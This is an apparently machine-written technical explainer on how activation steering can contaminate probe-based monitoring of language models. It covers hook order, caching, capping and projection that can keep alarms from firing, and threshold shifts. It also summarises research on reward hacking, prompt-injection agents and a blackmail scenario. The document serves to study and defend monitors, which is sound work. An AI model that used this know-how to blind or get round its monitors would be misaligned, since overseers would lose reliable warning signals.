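# Reading activations before steering: whether it keeps a monitoring signal uncontaminated

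## How a language model is read and steered while it runs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a score for every possible next piece of text based on the text so far. Software then picks one piece and appends it, and the network runs again. While computing the scores, the network produces large intermediate arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers read activations to detect things that the output may not show, such as a lie or a harmful purpose behind a request. They also steer the model by changing its activations while it runs, for example to make it refuse a request or stop flattering the user.

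The same direction in a model's activations can be used both to detect a behaviour and to steer it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fit such directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and evaluate each one as a detector and most of them as steering vectors too. When a system detects and steers in the same run, the steering changes activations that the detector may take as input. How well reading before steering prevents this depends on the order in which computations run inside the network.

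### One token through the network

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. PyTorch's *TransformerDecoder* module, which follows the Llama 2 architecture, has the usual parts: the embeddings, a stack of layers, a final normalisation, and an output stage that turns a vector into scores for the next token.

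The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer (many papers say "block") makes two additions:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the contribution of attention, and m(ℓ) is the contribution of a small network that works on each position separately. Layer 10 finishes before layer 11 starts, and nothing later in the same run changes layer 10's output. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 10 stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

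Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At each layer, every position computes a query, a key and a value from its residual stream. The model takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position up to and including its own, then converts the results into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to combine the values and multiplies the result by another matrix to get a(ℓ). Because no position attends to a later one, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not depend on later tokens, so software can store them in a cache instead of recomputing them. Each layer has its own cache entries, computed from the residual stream as it enters that layer.

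A forward pass is one run of the network through all its layers. The first pass usually processes all positions in the prompt in parallel, a step engineers call prefill. The vector at the last position then yields the scores for the next token, software picks a token, and that token's embedding enters the next pass. Each later pass processes one new token and reads everything older from the cache. One pass can therefore influence the next only through the token chosen from its scores and the cache entries it leaves behind.

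### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that turns an activation into a score for some property:

s = w·h + b

The vector w is a direction in activation space, b is a constant, and the system raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. To find w for deception, Bajwa and Poesio take 306 true facts and put each one under two system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. They cut the last five words off each fact so that the sentence could still end truthfully or not. The probe gets only the tokens of the truncated fact, because the system prompt contains the label and would make the task trivial.

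They compute w from such pairs in two ways. Logistic regression learns a boundary between the two classes, and w is the vector perpendicular to it. The "mass-mean" method needs no training and sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. Anything the two members of a pair share cancels in the subtraction.

A probe scores one vector, but a text has many tokens, so a designer must also choose which tokens' activations to use. Some probes average over the whole text and can't give a score until it is complete. Others use only the last token of the prompt, so a score is available before the model generates anything. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for AI agents that uses the last prompt token to estimate how likely the agent's next action is to follow a malicious instruction in a tool's output.

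Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it. Bajwa and Poesio also use AUROC, and note that it measures only the order of scores, not their absolute values. They avoid accuracy because it requires a fixed threshold, and no threshold carries over between their two kinds of probe or from the training data to new data. AUROC is a sensible choice for comparing probes, but a system that has to act on one conversation at a time can't rank conversations, so it needs a threshold. A disturbance that adds the same amount to every score is a serious problem for such a system, even though it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

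### Steering

The simplest kind of steering adds a vector to the residual stream. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, write it as

h̃ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The layer whose output changes is the steering layer. People commonly obtain v by running the model on examples with and without the target behaviour and subtracting the mean activations, v = μ⁺ − μ⁻. This is the mass-mean probe again, now pointed the other way: the same vector serves to measure the property and to produce it.

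How well steering works depends a good deal on which activations are averaged to make the vector. Ye and colleagues varied only this choice, on three open models and on targets that included refusal. Steering succeeded in 48% of cases on average when they used the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before any answer existed, and in 20% when they averaged over the tokens of answers that already displayed it. (Each figure is the best over a grid of layers and strengths, so an untuned setting would do worse.) Their explanation is that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that a record of what it has already written is less useful for steering. If so, the best place to collect a refusal vector is the last prompt token, which is also where a probe can read a request before the reply starts.

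The strength α has no natural unit, so Bajwa and Poesio scale each vector to make α = 1 move the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average activation with it. They try values from −2 to 2. These changes are large enough that, at α = 1, a probe that reads the steered vector would score an average harmless text like an average positive example.

Researchers also differ on which token positions they add the vector to. Bajwa and Poesio add it at every position. Ye and colleagues add it only during generation, not during prefill, so the prompt's cache entries stay the same as in the unsteered model.

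On the one model that Bajwa and Poesio tested, the best direction for reading was not reliably the best for steering, and reading and steering did not reliably work best at the same layer. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected better and mass-mean directions steered better. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they put down partly to the data. They also found that the layer that steers best can be well before the layer that detects best. If each tool is used at its best layer, the probe may then read activations that steering has already changed. Reading first may require moving the probe to a layer where it detects less well.

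### Hooks and their order

Reading and steering a model require no change to its own code. PyTorch, the framework in which most open models run, lets a user attach a function, called a hook, to any layer. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs each time a module has computed its output, and any value the hook returns replaces that output. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, has the same convention, and its guide, *The Hook System*, explains that a hook that returns nothing leaves the activation unchanged. The same mechanism can therefore be used to read activations or, by returning a changed value, to steer the model. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used forward hooks only to read, collecting the output of all 32 layers of Mistral-7B and all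 42 of Gemma-2-9B to train classifiers for emotions.

Now put both on the same layer:

```
def steer(module, inputs, h):
    return h + alpha * v           # replaces the layer's output

def read(module, inputs, h):
    log.append(dot(w, h) + b)      # returns nothing, changes nothing

layer[16].register_forward_hook(steer)
layer[16].register_forward_hook(read)    # added second, runs second
```

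`read` runs after `h` has been steered, so the log contains w·(h + αv) + b. Suppose the unsteered score is −1, steering adds 3, and the alarm threshold is 0. The log shows 2, which raises an alarm that the unsteered activation would not have raised. If the last two lines were swapped, the log would show −1. The model's output is the same in either order, so the mistake can't be detected from the generated text.

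A new hook on a module runs after the existing ones unless the user registers it with `prepend=True`, which puts it first. This rule comes from PyTorch's description, as reprinted in the documentation of the testing library Deepchecks, and TransformerLens follows it too. However, PyTorch also allows global hooks, which apply to every module and run before any hook on a specific module. If the steering is a global hook, a hook that reads activations on the layer itself will read them after they have been steered, even with `prepend=True`.

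In a PyTorch forum thread, *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a user had put one hook on an attention layer to disable parts of it and another to view the result, and reported that `prepend=True` fixed the order. The user was still puzzled that the attention weights in the log didn't change. This is expected, because the layer computes its attention weights before its output, and a forward hook runs only after the output exists.

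Even when the reading hook runs before the steering hook, the monitoring signal can be contaminated if the reading hook stores only a reference to the activation array. TransformerLens describes in-place modification, where a hook overwrites the numbers in the existing array, as a common pattern. If the steering hook does this, the stored activation changes too. The reading hook therefore has to copy the array or compute the score immediately, as `read` does above.

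Many users never write a reading hook and instead use the activations the library returns. For Hugging Face's Transformers library, the most widely used collection of open models, Hugging Face's *Model outputs* lists an optional result named `hidden_states`, with one array per layer. The arrays for layers after the steering layer must reflect the steering, because each layer computes its output from the altered one before it. Whether the steering layer's own array does depends on the library version. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that each model's own code used to collect these arrays as it went through the layers. Such code receives a layer's output after all hooks have run, so it stores the steered vector. The newer design collects the arrays with the library's own forward hooks, so the result depends on whether the library's hook or the user's runs first,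 which the guide doesn't specify. It is safest to test this by steering with a very large α and checking which arrays change.

Two smaller mistakes concern what the entries contain. In a Hugging Face forum question, *GPT2*, a user could not get a hook's output to match `hidden_states` in a model with 24 layers. The user had allowed for the list's 25 entries, the first of which is the embedding, but had put the hook on a component inside the layer, so it recorded what that component adds to the residual stream rather than the sum. vLLM is a popular engine for serving models to many users, and its *Hidden State Extraction* warns that the saved output of the last layer lacks the final normalisation. A probe trained on normalised vectors would give meaningless scores on it.

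Ko and colleagues' plug-in for the vLLM serving engine supports both reading activations ("passive programming") and steering them ("active programming"). By default, it builds both operations into precompiled sequences of GPU instructions for speed, and it uses PyTorch hooks only in a slower mode. In the default mode, whether reading comes before steering depends on where each operation sits in the sequence, not on the order in which hooks were registered. Of the plug-in's eight demonstrations, seven only read activations and one only steers them.

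### A harmful request and a refusal vector

Suppose an operator wants a 32-layer chatbot to refuse harmful requests and answer everything else normally. A probe reads the output of layer 12 at the last token of the prompt and produces a score. A gate, a rule that uses a reading to decide whether or how strongly to steer, compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, a hook at layer 16 adds a refusal vector, and the same forward pass continues to layer 32 and produces the first token of the reply, most likely the start of a refusal. Published systems for conditional steering work roughly this way.

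The layer-12 score is an early reading because the probe measured the activation before the steering in that forward pass had changed it. A second probe at layer 20 would give a late reading, as would one at layer 16 whose hook runs after the steering hook.

For the first token of the reply, the order looks safe because layer 12 finishes before layer 16 begins. In the second forward pass, the input is a token that the steered model produced, and the cache above layer 16 contains keys and values computed from altered activations. The layer-12 probe still gives a score before any steering in this pass, but the score the gate uses to decide may now partly reflect the refusal that the vector started, not just the user's request. The operator will also want to know whether the steering worked and whether the request needed it. If the late reading at layer 20 falls, the model may have changed its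 behavior, or the vector may simply have moved the activation along the probe's own direction, and the operator can't tell which from the reading alone.

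## What it means for a monitoring signal to be uncontaminated

The operator of the refusal chatbot wants the score that controls the steering to be free of the steering itself. That can mean three different things, and a score can pass one test and fail the next:

1. The vector-free standard: the steering vector is not in the activation that the probe reads.
2. The same-text standard: the score equals the same-text comparison, which is what the unsteered model would show on exactly the text produced so far.
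3. The own-text standard: the score equals the own-text comparison, which is what the unsteered model would show on the text it would have written itself.

An early reading meets the vector-free standard by definition, and checking the order of the hooks is enough to confirm this. The other two standards concern the value of the score, so checking them directly requires running the model again without steering.

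The layer-12 score meets all three standards at the first token of the chatbot's first reply, because the steering has not acted on anything yet. After that token, the score can meet some of the standards without meeting the others.

### Where the standards come apart

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) steers a model by changing its cache once, before it generates a reply. The method runs the prompt normally, then adds vectors to the cached keys and values of one token at the end of the prompt, at every layer. Nothing is added to the tokens generated afterward, so a probe on the reply reads activations with no vector added directly to them. Its scores can still differ from the unsteered model's scores on the same text, because attention at every layer mixes the altered cache entries into each new token. Steering raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy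 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 74.3% to 79.3%. The model's top-scoring token was always chosen, with no random sampling, so an answer could change only if the activations behind it changed.

Ordinary steering can also contaminate a probe's reading through the cache. Suppose the operator adds the refusal vector at layer 16 only while the network processes the prompt, and a probe at layer 20 reads the reply. No reply token receives the vector, but layers 17 to 20 attend to cache entries that carry its effects. The layer-12 probe is unaffected because all the cache entries it depends on lie below the steering layer (proved later).

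The layer-12 score can therefore meet the same-text standard for the whole reply and still miss the own-text standard. If the steered reply opens with an apology where the unsteered model would have opened with "Sure", the probe reads the apology from the second forward pass onwards. Its score is correct for that text, but it isn't the score the probe would have given if the model had complied.

An experiment by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gives an idea of how much the text alone can matter. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards topics unrelated to the question, for example towards body positions while it explained how to calculate a probability. Occasionally the model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and started again. They found no such restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. Then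 they gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of replies written under steering and let it continue, and it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases. They took these openings from replies in which the steered model had itself recovered, so the rate for typical steered text may well be lower. The experiment measured behaviour, not probe scores. Some activations must differ for the behaviour to differ, but a particular probe might not pick up the difference.

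A little notation helps to keep the two effects apart. Let x be the text produced under steering and y the text the unsteered model would have written. Let s be the score in the steered run, and s₀ the unsteered model's score on a given text. Then

s − s₀(y) = [s − s₀(x)] + [s₀(x) − s₀(y)]

The first bracket is how much steering distorts the reading of a fixed text, and it is zero when the same-text standard holds. The second bracket is how much steering changes the reading by changing the words. The own-text standard requires the two to sum to zero.

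Off-topic text and an active steering vector can shift a monitoring score in opposite directions. The matched comparison by McKenzie and colleagues illustrates this if restart rates stand in for scores. The off-topic text raised the restart rate from zero to 7.0–13.5%, and the active vector lowered it to 2–3%. Comparing only the steered and unsteered runs would show a change of 2–3 points and underestimate both effects.

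The own-text comparison is also less well defined than the other one. When software picks tokens at random in proportion to their scores, the model could have written any of a range of texts. Once two replies diverge, tokens at the same position no longer correspond. In practice, the comparison has to use whole replies, averaged over several samples.

### What the signal is for

Which standard matters depends on what the operator does with the score.

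A gate's score should indicate whether the model would go wrong without further steering, given the text that actually exists, so the gate needs the same-text standard. The vector-free standard is too weak because altered cache entries can shift the score, and the own-text standard concerns a conversation that didn't happen. A gate that meets the same-text standard can still be unstable. If it takes a new reading at every token, a successful refusal may lower the score below the threshold and switch off the steering in the middle of the reply. Better measurement won't fix this, because the score is accurate and the gate is reacting to text its own steering produced.

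Judging whether the steering worked takes a second reading in addition to the early one, as the evidence on judging steering will show. A score that meets the own-text standard contains no effect of the steering, so it can only serve as the baseline. The operator also needs a reading of the reply the model produced, ideally one that meets the same-text standard, so that the vector's direct effect on the probe isn't mistaken for a change in the reply. The difference between the two readings is the second bracket above.

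A warning of dangerous output should go off whatever the cause, including steering. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steered three open models on one safety property at a time (refusal, hallucination or bias) and measured how other behaviours changed. Social behaviours such as sycophancy degraded most, by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, by up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others.

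Gated steering intervenes only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored vector. In tests, the gate reduced the side effects of steering on most targets but didn't remove them. Steering Llama-3.1-8B against one kind of hallucination still left it more willing to comply with harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral judgement. Because the gate reads the prompt's activations, even a perfectly clean reading can't show this damage, which happens afterwards. An operator who relied on that reading as a safety warning would miss the damage.

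A warning therefore has to reflect the steering's effects. Replaying the finished reply meets the same-text standard and still captures those effects, because they appear in the words. But a replay comes too late when an AI agent is about to send an email, because the danger lies in tokens the model has not written yet, which the vector is helping to choose. A warning at that point needs a reading taken after the vector is added, from a probe tested on steered activations.

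| Use of the signal | Question | Standard it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to steer | Would the unsteered model go wrong from here? | Same-text |
| Judging whether the steering worked | How does the reply differ from the one the model would have written? | Own-text for the baseline, same-text for the actual reply |
| Warning about the output | Is this reply or action dangerous, whatever the cause? | None of the three as such; the signal must include the steering's effects |

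### A thermostat beside the heater

A thermostat is a useful check on these distinctions because it also measures the thing it changes. *Automatic and Programmable Thermostats*, a 1997 fact sheet by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) for the Department of Energy, advises keeping thermostats away from sunlight, drafts, doorways and windows to prevent "ghost readings". A heater right beside the thermometer would be worse, because the thermometer would soon show 25 °C and the heating would stop while the rest of the room was at 15 °C.

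Suppose the owner moves the thermometer to the far wall, where the heater no longer warms it directly, and after an hour it shows 19 °C. This is the room's real temperature, and the right number for deciding whether to keep heating. To judge the heater's effect, the owner also needs a baseline, the temperature the room would have had if the heater had never run, which might be 8 °C. A sensor shielded from the heater's warmth would be useless for warning that the heater is about to start a fire. These three uses need different measurements, and much the same is true when monitoring a language model.

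Many mechanical thermostats are designed to contaminate their own temperature reading. A small resistor warms the sensor while the heating runs, so the furnace stops slightly early and the room doesn't get too warm. This works because the installer can set how much heat the resistor adds. Similarly, a gate could in principle work with a contaminated score if its designer knew how far the steering moves that score.

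The comparison is inexact in several ways. A heater can only raise the thermometer's reading, while a steering vector can push a score either way. A room cools after the heater stops, but the words a model wrote under steering stay in the context for the rest of the conversation. On the other hand, anyone with access to the model can replay a finished text without steering, whereas nobody can rerun an evening without the heater. Most importantly, a thermometer measures temperature, while a probe measures whatever separated its training examples, which may not be the property its designer had in mind.

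### Contamination and invalidity

A reading is contaminated if the steering has changed it. It is invalid if it tracks something other than the property of interest, such as something that correlated with it in the training data. Reading before steering can prevent contamination but not invalidity.

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (ICML 2026), Fomin, David and LeVi reported how large the second problem can be. They tested three methods on three model families to see whether readings taken before a model acts can predict harmful text or tool use. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the unsafe beginning of a text and trained probes on the last token of that beginning. The probes identified the domain of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points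 higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one domain also gave no benefit on another in five of six pairings.

Their other two tests failed in different ways. In a Qwen coding model, a direction separated a fine-tuned version from the original with an AUC of 1.000. But readings along that direction stayed below the alarm threshold in all 143 contexts they audited just before the model's turn, and in all 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text. In Gemma-3-27B, they read emotion vectors in a scenario where the model might resort to blackmail. Two versions of the scenario that began with the same text produced indistinguishable activations until the first word that differed. The architecture guarantees this, so no reading taken on the shared text could predict which version would follow.

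A probe's errors may come partly from its training examples. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) studied agents that encounter malicious instructions hidden in emails or other tool results. Of 280 cases with Qwen2.5-7B, 141 ended in an unsafe tool call, 99 contained an attack that the agent didn't follow, and 40 contained no attack. A probe trained on unsafe cases against all others learned to detect the attack. It separated the 99 from the 40 with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC for predicting which attacked agents would make the unsafe call was only 0.672. It raised an early alarm in all 240 attacked cases, so a gate built on it would have steered unnecessarily in the 99 where the agent didn't follow the attack, even without contamination.

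When Sinha then trained only on attacked cases, the same kind of probe improved to 0.763, and a logistic-regression probe reached 0.853. However, a simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.855, so the activations offered no advantage over the visible text on these cases. Sinha presents the choice of training examples as "one candidate explanation" for the results of Fomin and colleagues, but did not rerun their data. The pattern also varied by model. In Mistral-7B, the probe trained the usual way predicted the unsafe call fairly well (0.835) but tended to score attacked cases lower than unattacked ones (0.282).

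An early reading can still predict some things. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the last token before a model starts its written reasoning and could predict its answer. An early reading has to be validated separately for each property, and probably for each model.

Running the probe on labelled examples with the steering off (α = 0) distinguishes contamination from an invalid probe, because only the invalid probe will still be wrong. The timing of the failure can also help. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) describes a probe that gave scores of around one in a billion while a model in training learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. The scores were already that low at the first recorded step, so training had not pushed them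 down. The probe had passed a test at one token position but had no usable range at the position where the training setup read it.

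## What steering does to a reading taken after it

In the example with two hooks on one layer, steering raised a score from −1 to 2 and set off a false alarm. Steering in the opposite direction can suppress a real alarm. An operator can calculate the size of the effect on a linear probe with simple arithmetic at the steering layer, but has to measure it in later layers.

### The shift at the steering layer

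A linear probe gives the unsteered activation h the score s = w·h + b. If steering adds αv, the same probe gives

s′ = w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

The last term doesn't contain h. The shift depends only on the steering strength α and the dot product of the probe's direction with the steering vector, so at a fixed α every input's reading shifts by the same amount.

Suppose a request scores 2.0 and the alarm threshold is 1.5. The operator steers with α = −4, and w·v is 0.3. A reading taken after steering is 2.0 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8, so the alarm does not go off. A reading of the same token taken before steering would still be 2.0.

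With a difference-in-means vector at α = 1, steering shifts the probe's score by w·μ⁺ − w·μ⁻, which is the difference between its average scores for the two groups of examples. This holds for both logistic regression and mass-mean probes, so training the probe differently does not prevent the shift.

If the probe and the steering vector represent different properties, steering can move the probe's score in an unexpected direction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) computed one direction from passages where a coding model decides to cheat on a test and another from passages where it explicitly declines to cheat. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, which means they partly point the same way. Adding the declining direction would therefore raise the score of a probe that uses the cheating direction.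 The researchers attribute the overlap to both kinds of passage marking a decision, usually just before the model calls a tool. They removed it by scaling both directions to the same length and subtracting one from the other.

The size of the shift also depends on the length of v. *Steering Awareness*, a 2025 paper on whether models can notice that someone is steering them, leaves each vector at its natural length, so the same α can produce quite different shifts for different concepts.

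### Rankings and thresholds

A constant shift moves every score equally, so it keeps their ranking the same but can change the alarm's decisions. In the example, s − 1.2 exceeds 1.5 only when s exceeds 2.7, so the alarm misses every request with an early score above 1.5 but no higher than 2.7.

An operator who knows w·v can fix the problem by lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.3. Otherwise, the operator has to set a new threshold from examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) puts the minimum at 59 independent harmless examples if the operator wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of harmless cases raise an alarm. If more than 5% of harmless cases scored above a threshold, the chance that 59 independent harmless examples would all fall below it is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The operator can't use these examples to estimate how many harmful cases the alarm will catch.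 The examples also apply to only one steering vector at one strength, so a system that uses several would need new examples for each.

The shift is the same for every input only if steering reaches the same share of the tokens the probe uses. *Steering Awareness* adds its vectors only at the last prompt token. If this shifted the score at that token by −1.2, the score of a probe that averages over the whole prompt would shift by −0.12 on a ten-token prompt and by −0.012 on a hundred-token prompt. This difference could reverse the order of two prompts with close scores.

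A gate causes a bigger problem because it steers some inputs and leaves others alone. Suppose it steers only when the early reading exceeds 1.5. Request A scores 2.0, so the gate steers it and its late reading drops to 0.8. Request B scores 1.0, so it isn't steered and its late reading is still 1.0. The more suspicious request now has the lower score, and any threshold low enough to catch A also catches B. The operator can still recover the original scores at this layer if the system logged when it steered and how strongly. Without that log, a late reading of 0.8 could come from a steered request that started at 2.0 or an unsteered one that started at 0.8.

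Some methods choose a different steering strength, α, for every token. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compresses each activation to fewer dimensions and measures its distance from examples of the desired behaviour. It then picks the largest α that keeps the steered activation within a distance that covers 95% of those examples. Whenever steering can reach that region, this α puts the activation on its edge. A monitor that measured the same distance afterwards would get the same value whether the token started close to the examples or far from them.

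### What addition, projection and floors destroy

Steering can add a fixed vector, remove a direction from the activation entirely, or intervene only when the reading is too low or too high. These operations differ in how much of the original reading an operator can reconstruct afterwards.

Let u be a unit vector and let p = u·h be the reading along it before steering. For simplicity, suppose the steering also acts along u.

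| Operation | New activation | Reading along u afterwards | What the operator can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αu | p + α | The exact reading, by subtracting α |
| Projection | h − pu | 0 | Nothing about p |
| Floor at τ | h + max(0, τ − p)u | max(p, τ) | The exact reading if it was above τ; otherwise only that it was τ or lower |
| Cap at τ | h − max(0, p − τ)u | min(p, τ) | The exact reading if it was below τ; otherwise only that it was τ or higher |

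Meek and colleagues write the formulas for addition, floors and caps in this form and give the reading after each. With a floor at 0, readings of −3 and −1 both become 0, so they can't be told apart by reading the steered activation along u. The floor leaves a reading of 2 unchanged, whereas projection sets all three readings to 0.

Projection can also change how a probe for a different property ranks inputs. If the probe has direction w, projection subtracts (w·u)p from its score, and this amount varies with the input unless w is orthogonal to u. Addition at a fixed strength can't change the ranking on a linear probe at the same layer.

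Capping, which Meek and colleagues take from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), can stop a monitor's alarm from ever going off. If the alarm threshold is at or above the cap, no reading taken along that direction after capping can exceed the threshold, however strongly the original activation pointed towards the behaviour. A reading exactly at the cap shows that the cap was probably active, which may be enough to count interventions, but it doesn't show how severe each case was.

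The severity could matter for detecting cheating. When Meek and colleagues read their direction token by token at layer 35 of Qwen3.5-27B, the readings were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. They suspected that the highest reading in a stretch of text predicts cheating better than the average does. A cap at the same layer cuts off these peaks, so a monitor that relies on them has to read the activations before the cap is applied.

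The operation that preserves the most information isn't necessarily worse at changing behaviour. Without steering, the model cheated 27% of the time on programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. Capping reduced this to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on ordinary problems. Adding a vector optimised for this purpose reduced it to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the ordinary problems, up from 75%. These results come from one model and mainly one set of tasks, and the best addition used a different vector from some of the caps, so they don't settle which operation works better in general.

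### Why the shift can't simply be subtracted in later layers

Suppose the steering layer is 16 and the probe reads layer 20. The added vector is still in the residual stream, but layers 17 to 20 have computed their own contributions from altered inputs. The total shift in the score is

s′ − s = α(w·v) + w·Δ

where Δ is the change in everything that attention and the small per-position networks wrote in between. The first term is the same for every input. The second depends on the activation that steering started from, for three reasons.

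The first reason is normalisation. Each part of a layer receives a copy of the residual stream vector divided by its overall size. The model then applies learned scale factors, which the following example ignores. If the stream has only two dimensions and the activation is (9, 12), its length is 15 and the normalised copy is (0.6, 0.8). Steering that adds 7 to the first number changes the activation to (16, 12), which has length 20, so the normalised copy becomes (0.8, 0.6). The second number in the copy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 even though the steering vector has no component in that dimension. If the activation were (0, 12), the same steering would lower that number only from 1 to 0.86.

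Attention adds a further dependence on the input, because the altered activations produce different queries and keys, which may change how much weight the model gives each token. The effect on the values is simpler. If the same vector is added to the values at every position, it contributes a constant to the attention output, because the attention weights sum to one.

The per-position networks are nonlinear, so equal changes to their inputs can produce unequal changes in their outputs. For example, a simple unit might output its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If steering lowers every input by 2, an input of 3 becomes 1, and the output falls by 2. An input of 1 becomes −1, and the output falls by only 1. An input of −1 becomes −3, and the output stays at zero. Current models use smoother functions, but the effect of a constant shift still depends on the original input.

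As a result, steering can still change the reading of an orthogonal probe (one with w·v = 0) in later layers. The reading doesn't change at layer 16, where steering adds v, but by layer 20 it may have shifted by w·Δ, which varies with the input.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured how quickly the shift caused by a constant steering vector starts to differ between tokens in later layers. They trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, added one at a single layer, and subtracted the unsteered activations from the steered ones in every later layer. Then they compared the direction of each token's shift with that of the average shift. One layer after the steering, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.8. It declined over the following layers but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the end of the network.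 Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with the lowest values in the middle layers.

If a shift has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the average shift, its component perpendicular to the average is still 0.6 times as long as the whole shift. At a similarity of 0.3, that component is about 0.95 times as long. Subtracting the average shift would therefore remove much of the error just after the steering layer, but perhaps very little in later layers.

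Sinii and colleagues also found that the shift steering produced at a later layer was nearly orthogonal to the steering vector they had trained for that layer. A probe that used the later layer's vector as its direction might give almost the same reading even while steering changed the model's behaviour. An unchanged reading at a later layer is therefore weak evidence that steering had no effect. However, their vectors were trained with reinforcement learning, and vectors computed as differences in means may stay more similar from layer to layer.

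People who steer at several layers face the same difficulty, because a vector computed from unsteered activations may not suit activations that steering at earlier layers has already changed. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a method that computes the vectors one layer at a time, with steering applied at the earlier layers.

### Later components can partly undo the change

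The term w·Δ can also have a systematic direction. Researchers discovered this by ablation, which means deleting or replacing one component's output and observing how the rest of the network changes. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the result to individual attention heads and ordinary training text, and found that the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

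Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal behind the verdict. They changed this signal in steps rather than deleting it, moving it from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to the value it would have for the opposite statement, and beyond. At each step they measured how much units later in the model contributed to the verdict.

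They write the contribution of such a unit as

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at full reversal. γ is a fixed coupling between the unit and the upstream signal, and "own" is what the unit contributes apart from that signal. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. The coupling was negative in 52 of these, so they already opposed the signal in the normal model, while the other 16 reinforced it. When Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal, the opposition weakened too, and the verdict changed less than it otherwise would have. Lines they fitted at three values of λ also predicted the values in between reasonably well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

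On this account, a unit that was counteracting the signal does so less because the signal is weaker, and nothing switches on to repair the damage. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the strength of a coupling from the model's weights alone. The 2024 work had attributed part of the self-repair to normalisation, but in their audit normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response.

A monitor's late reading can therefore understate or overstate the change made at the steering layer, depending on which units lie in between. Projection sets the reading along u to zero at layer 16, but this may not last, because later units that get the same information by another route can write it back into the stream. A probe at layer 20 could then give a non-zero score that partly reflects the input, but it would be hard to know how far to trust that score.

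A linear response would make the distortion easier to model, but the response was linear only between λ = 1 and λ = −1 (full reversal) and levelled off beyond that. Full reversal corresponds roughly to α = 1 on Bajwa and Poesio's scale. If the result carries over from single neurons to whole steering vectors, a linear correction would not work at their strongest setting, α = 2.

That assumption is doubtful, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and read the verdict at one token. They also chose units whose weights had a recognisable link to words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 probably doesn't hold for the whole network.

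### Probes tested on steered activations

One remedy is to train the probe on steered activations so that it learns to account for the shift. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well such a probe generalises, although its probes predict steering success and are not safety monitors. The researchers steered three small open models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or adopting a formal tone. The probes had to predict from the first few tokens whether the steering would be too weak, succeed, or be so strong that the answer no longer made sense.

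Each of these "single-state" probes was a logistic regression on one activation, from one token and one layer. Fan and colleagues trained separate probes for four token positions and seven layers, from the steering layer to 15 layers after it. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false detections in each outcome and weights the three outcomes equally. On concepts from the training data, the best single-state probe was competitive with their main method, SteerBoost, which compares steered activations with unsteered ones. On 30 concepts the probes had not seen, the best probe's score fell by about 9 to 13 points for every combination of model and steering method. The best token and layer also varied between combinations.

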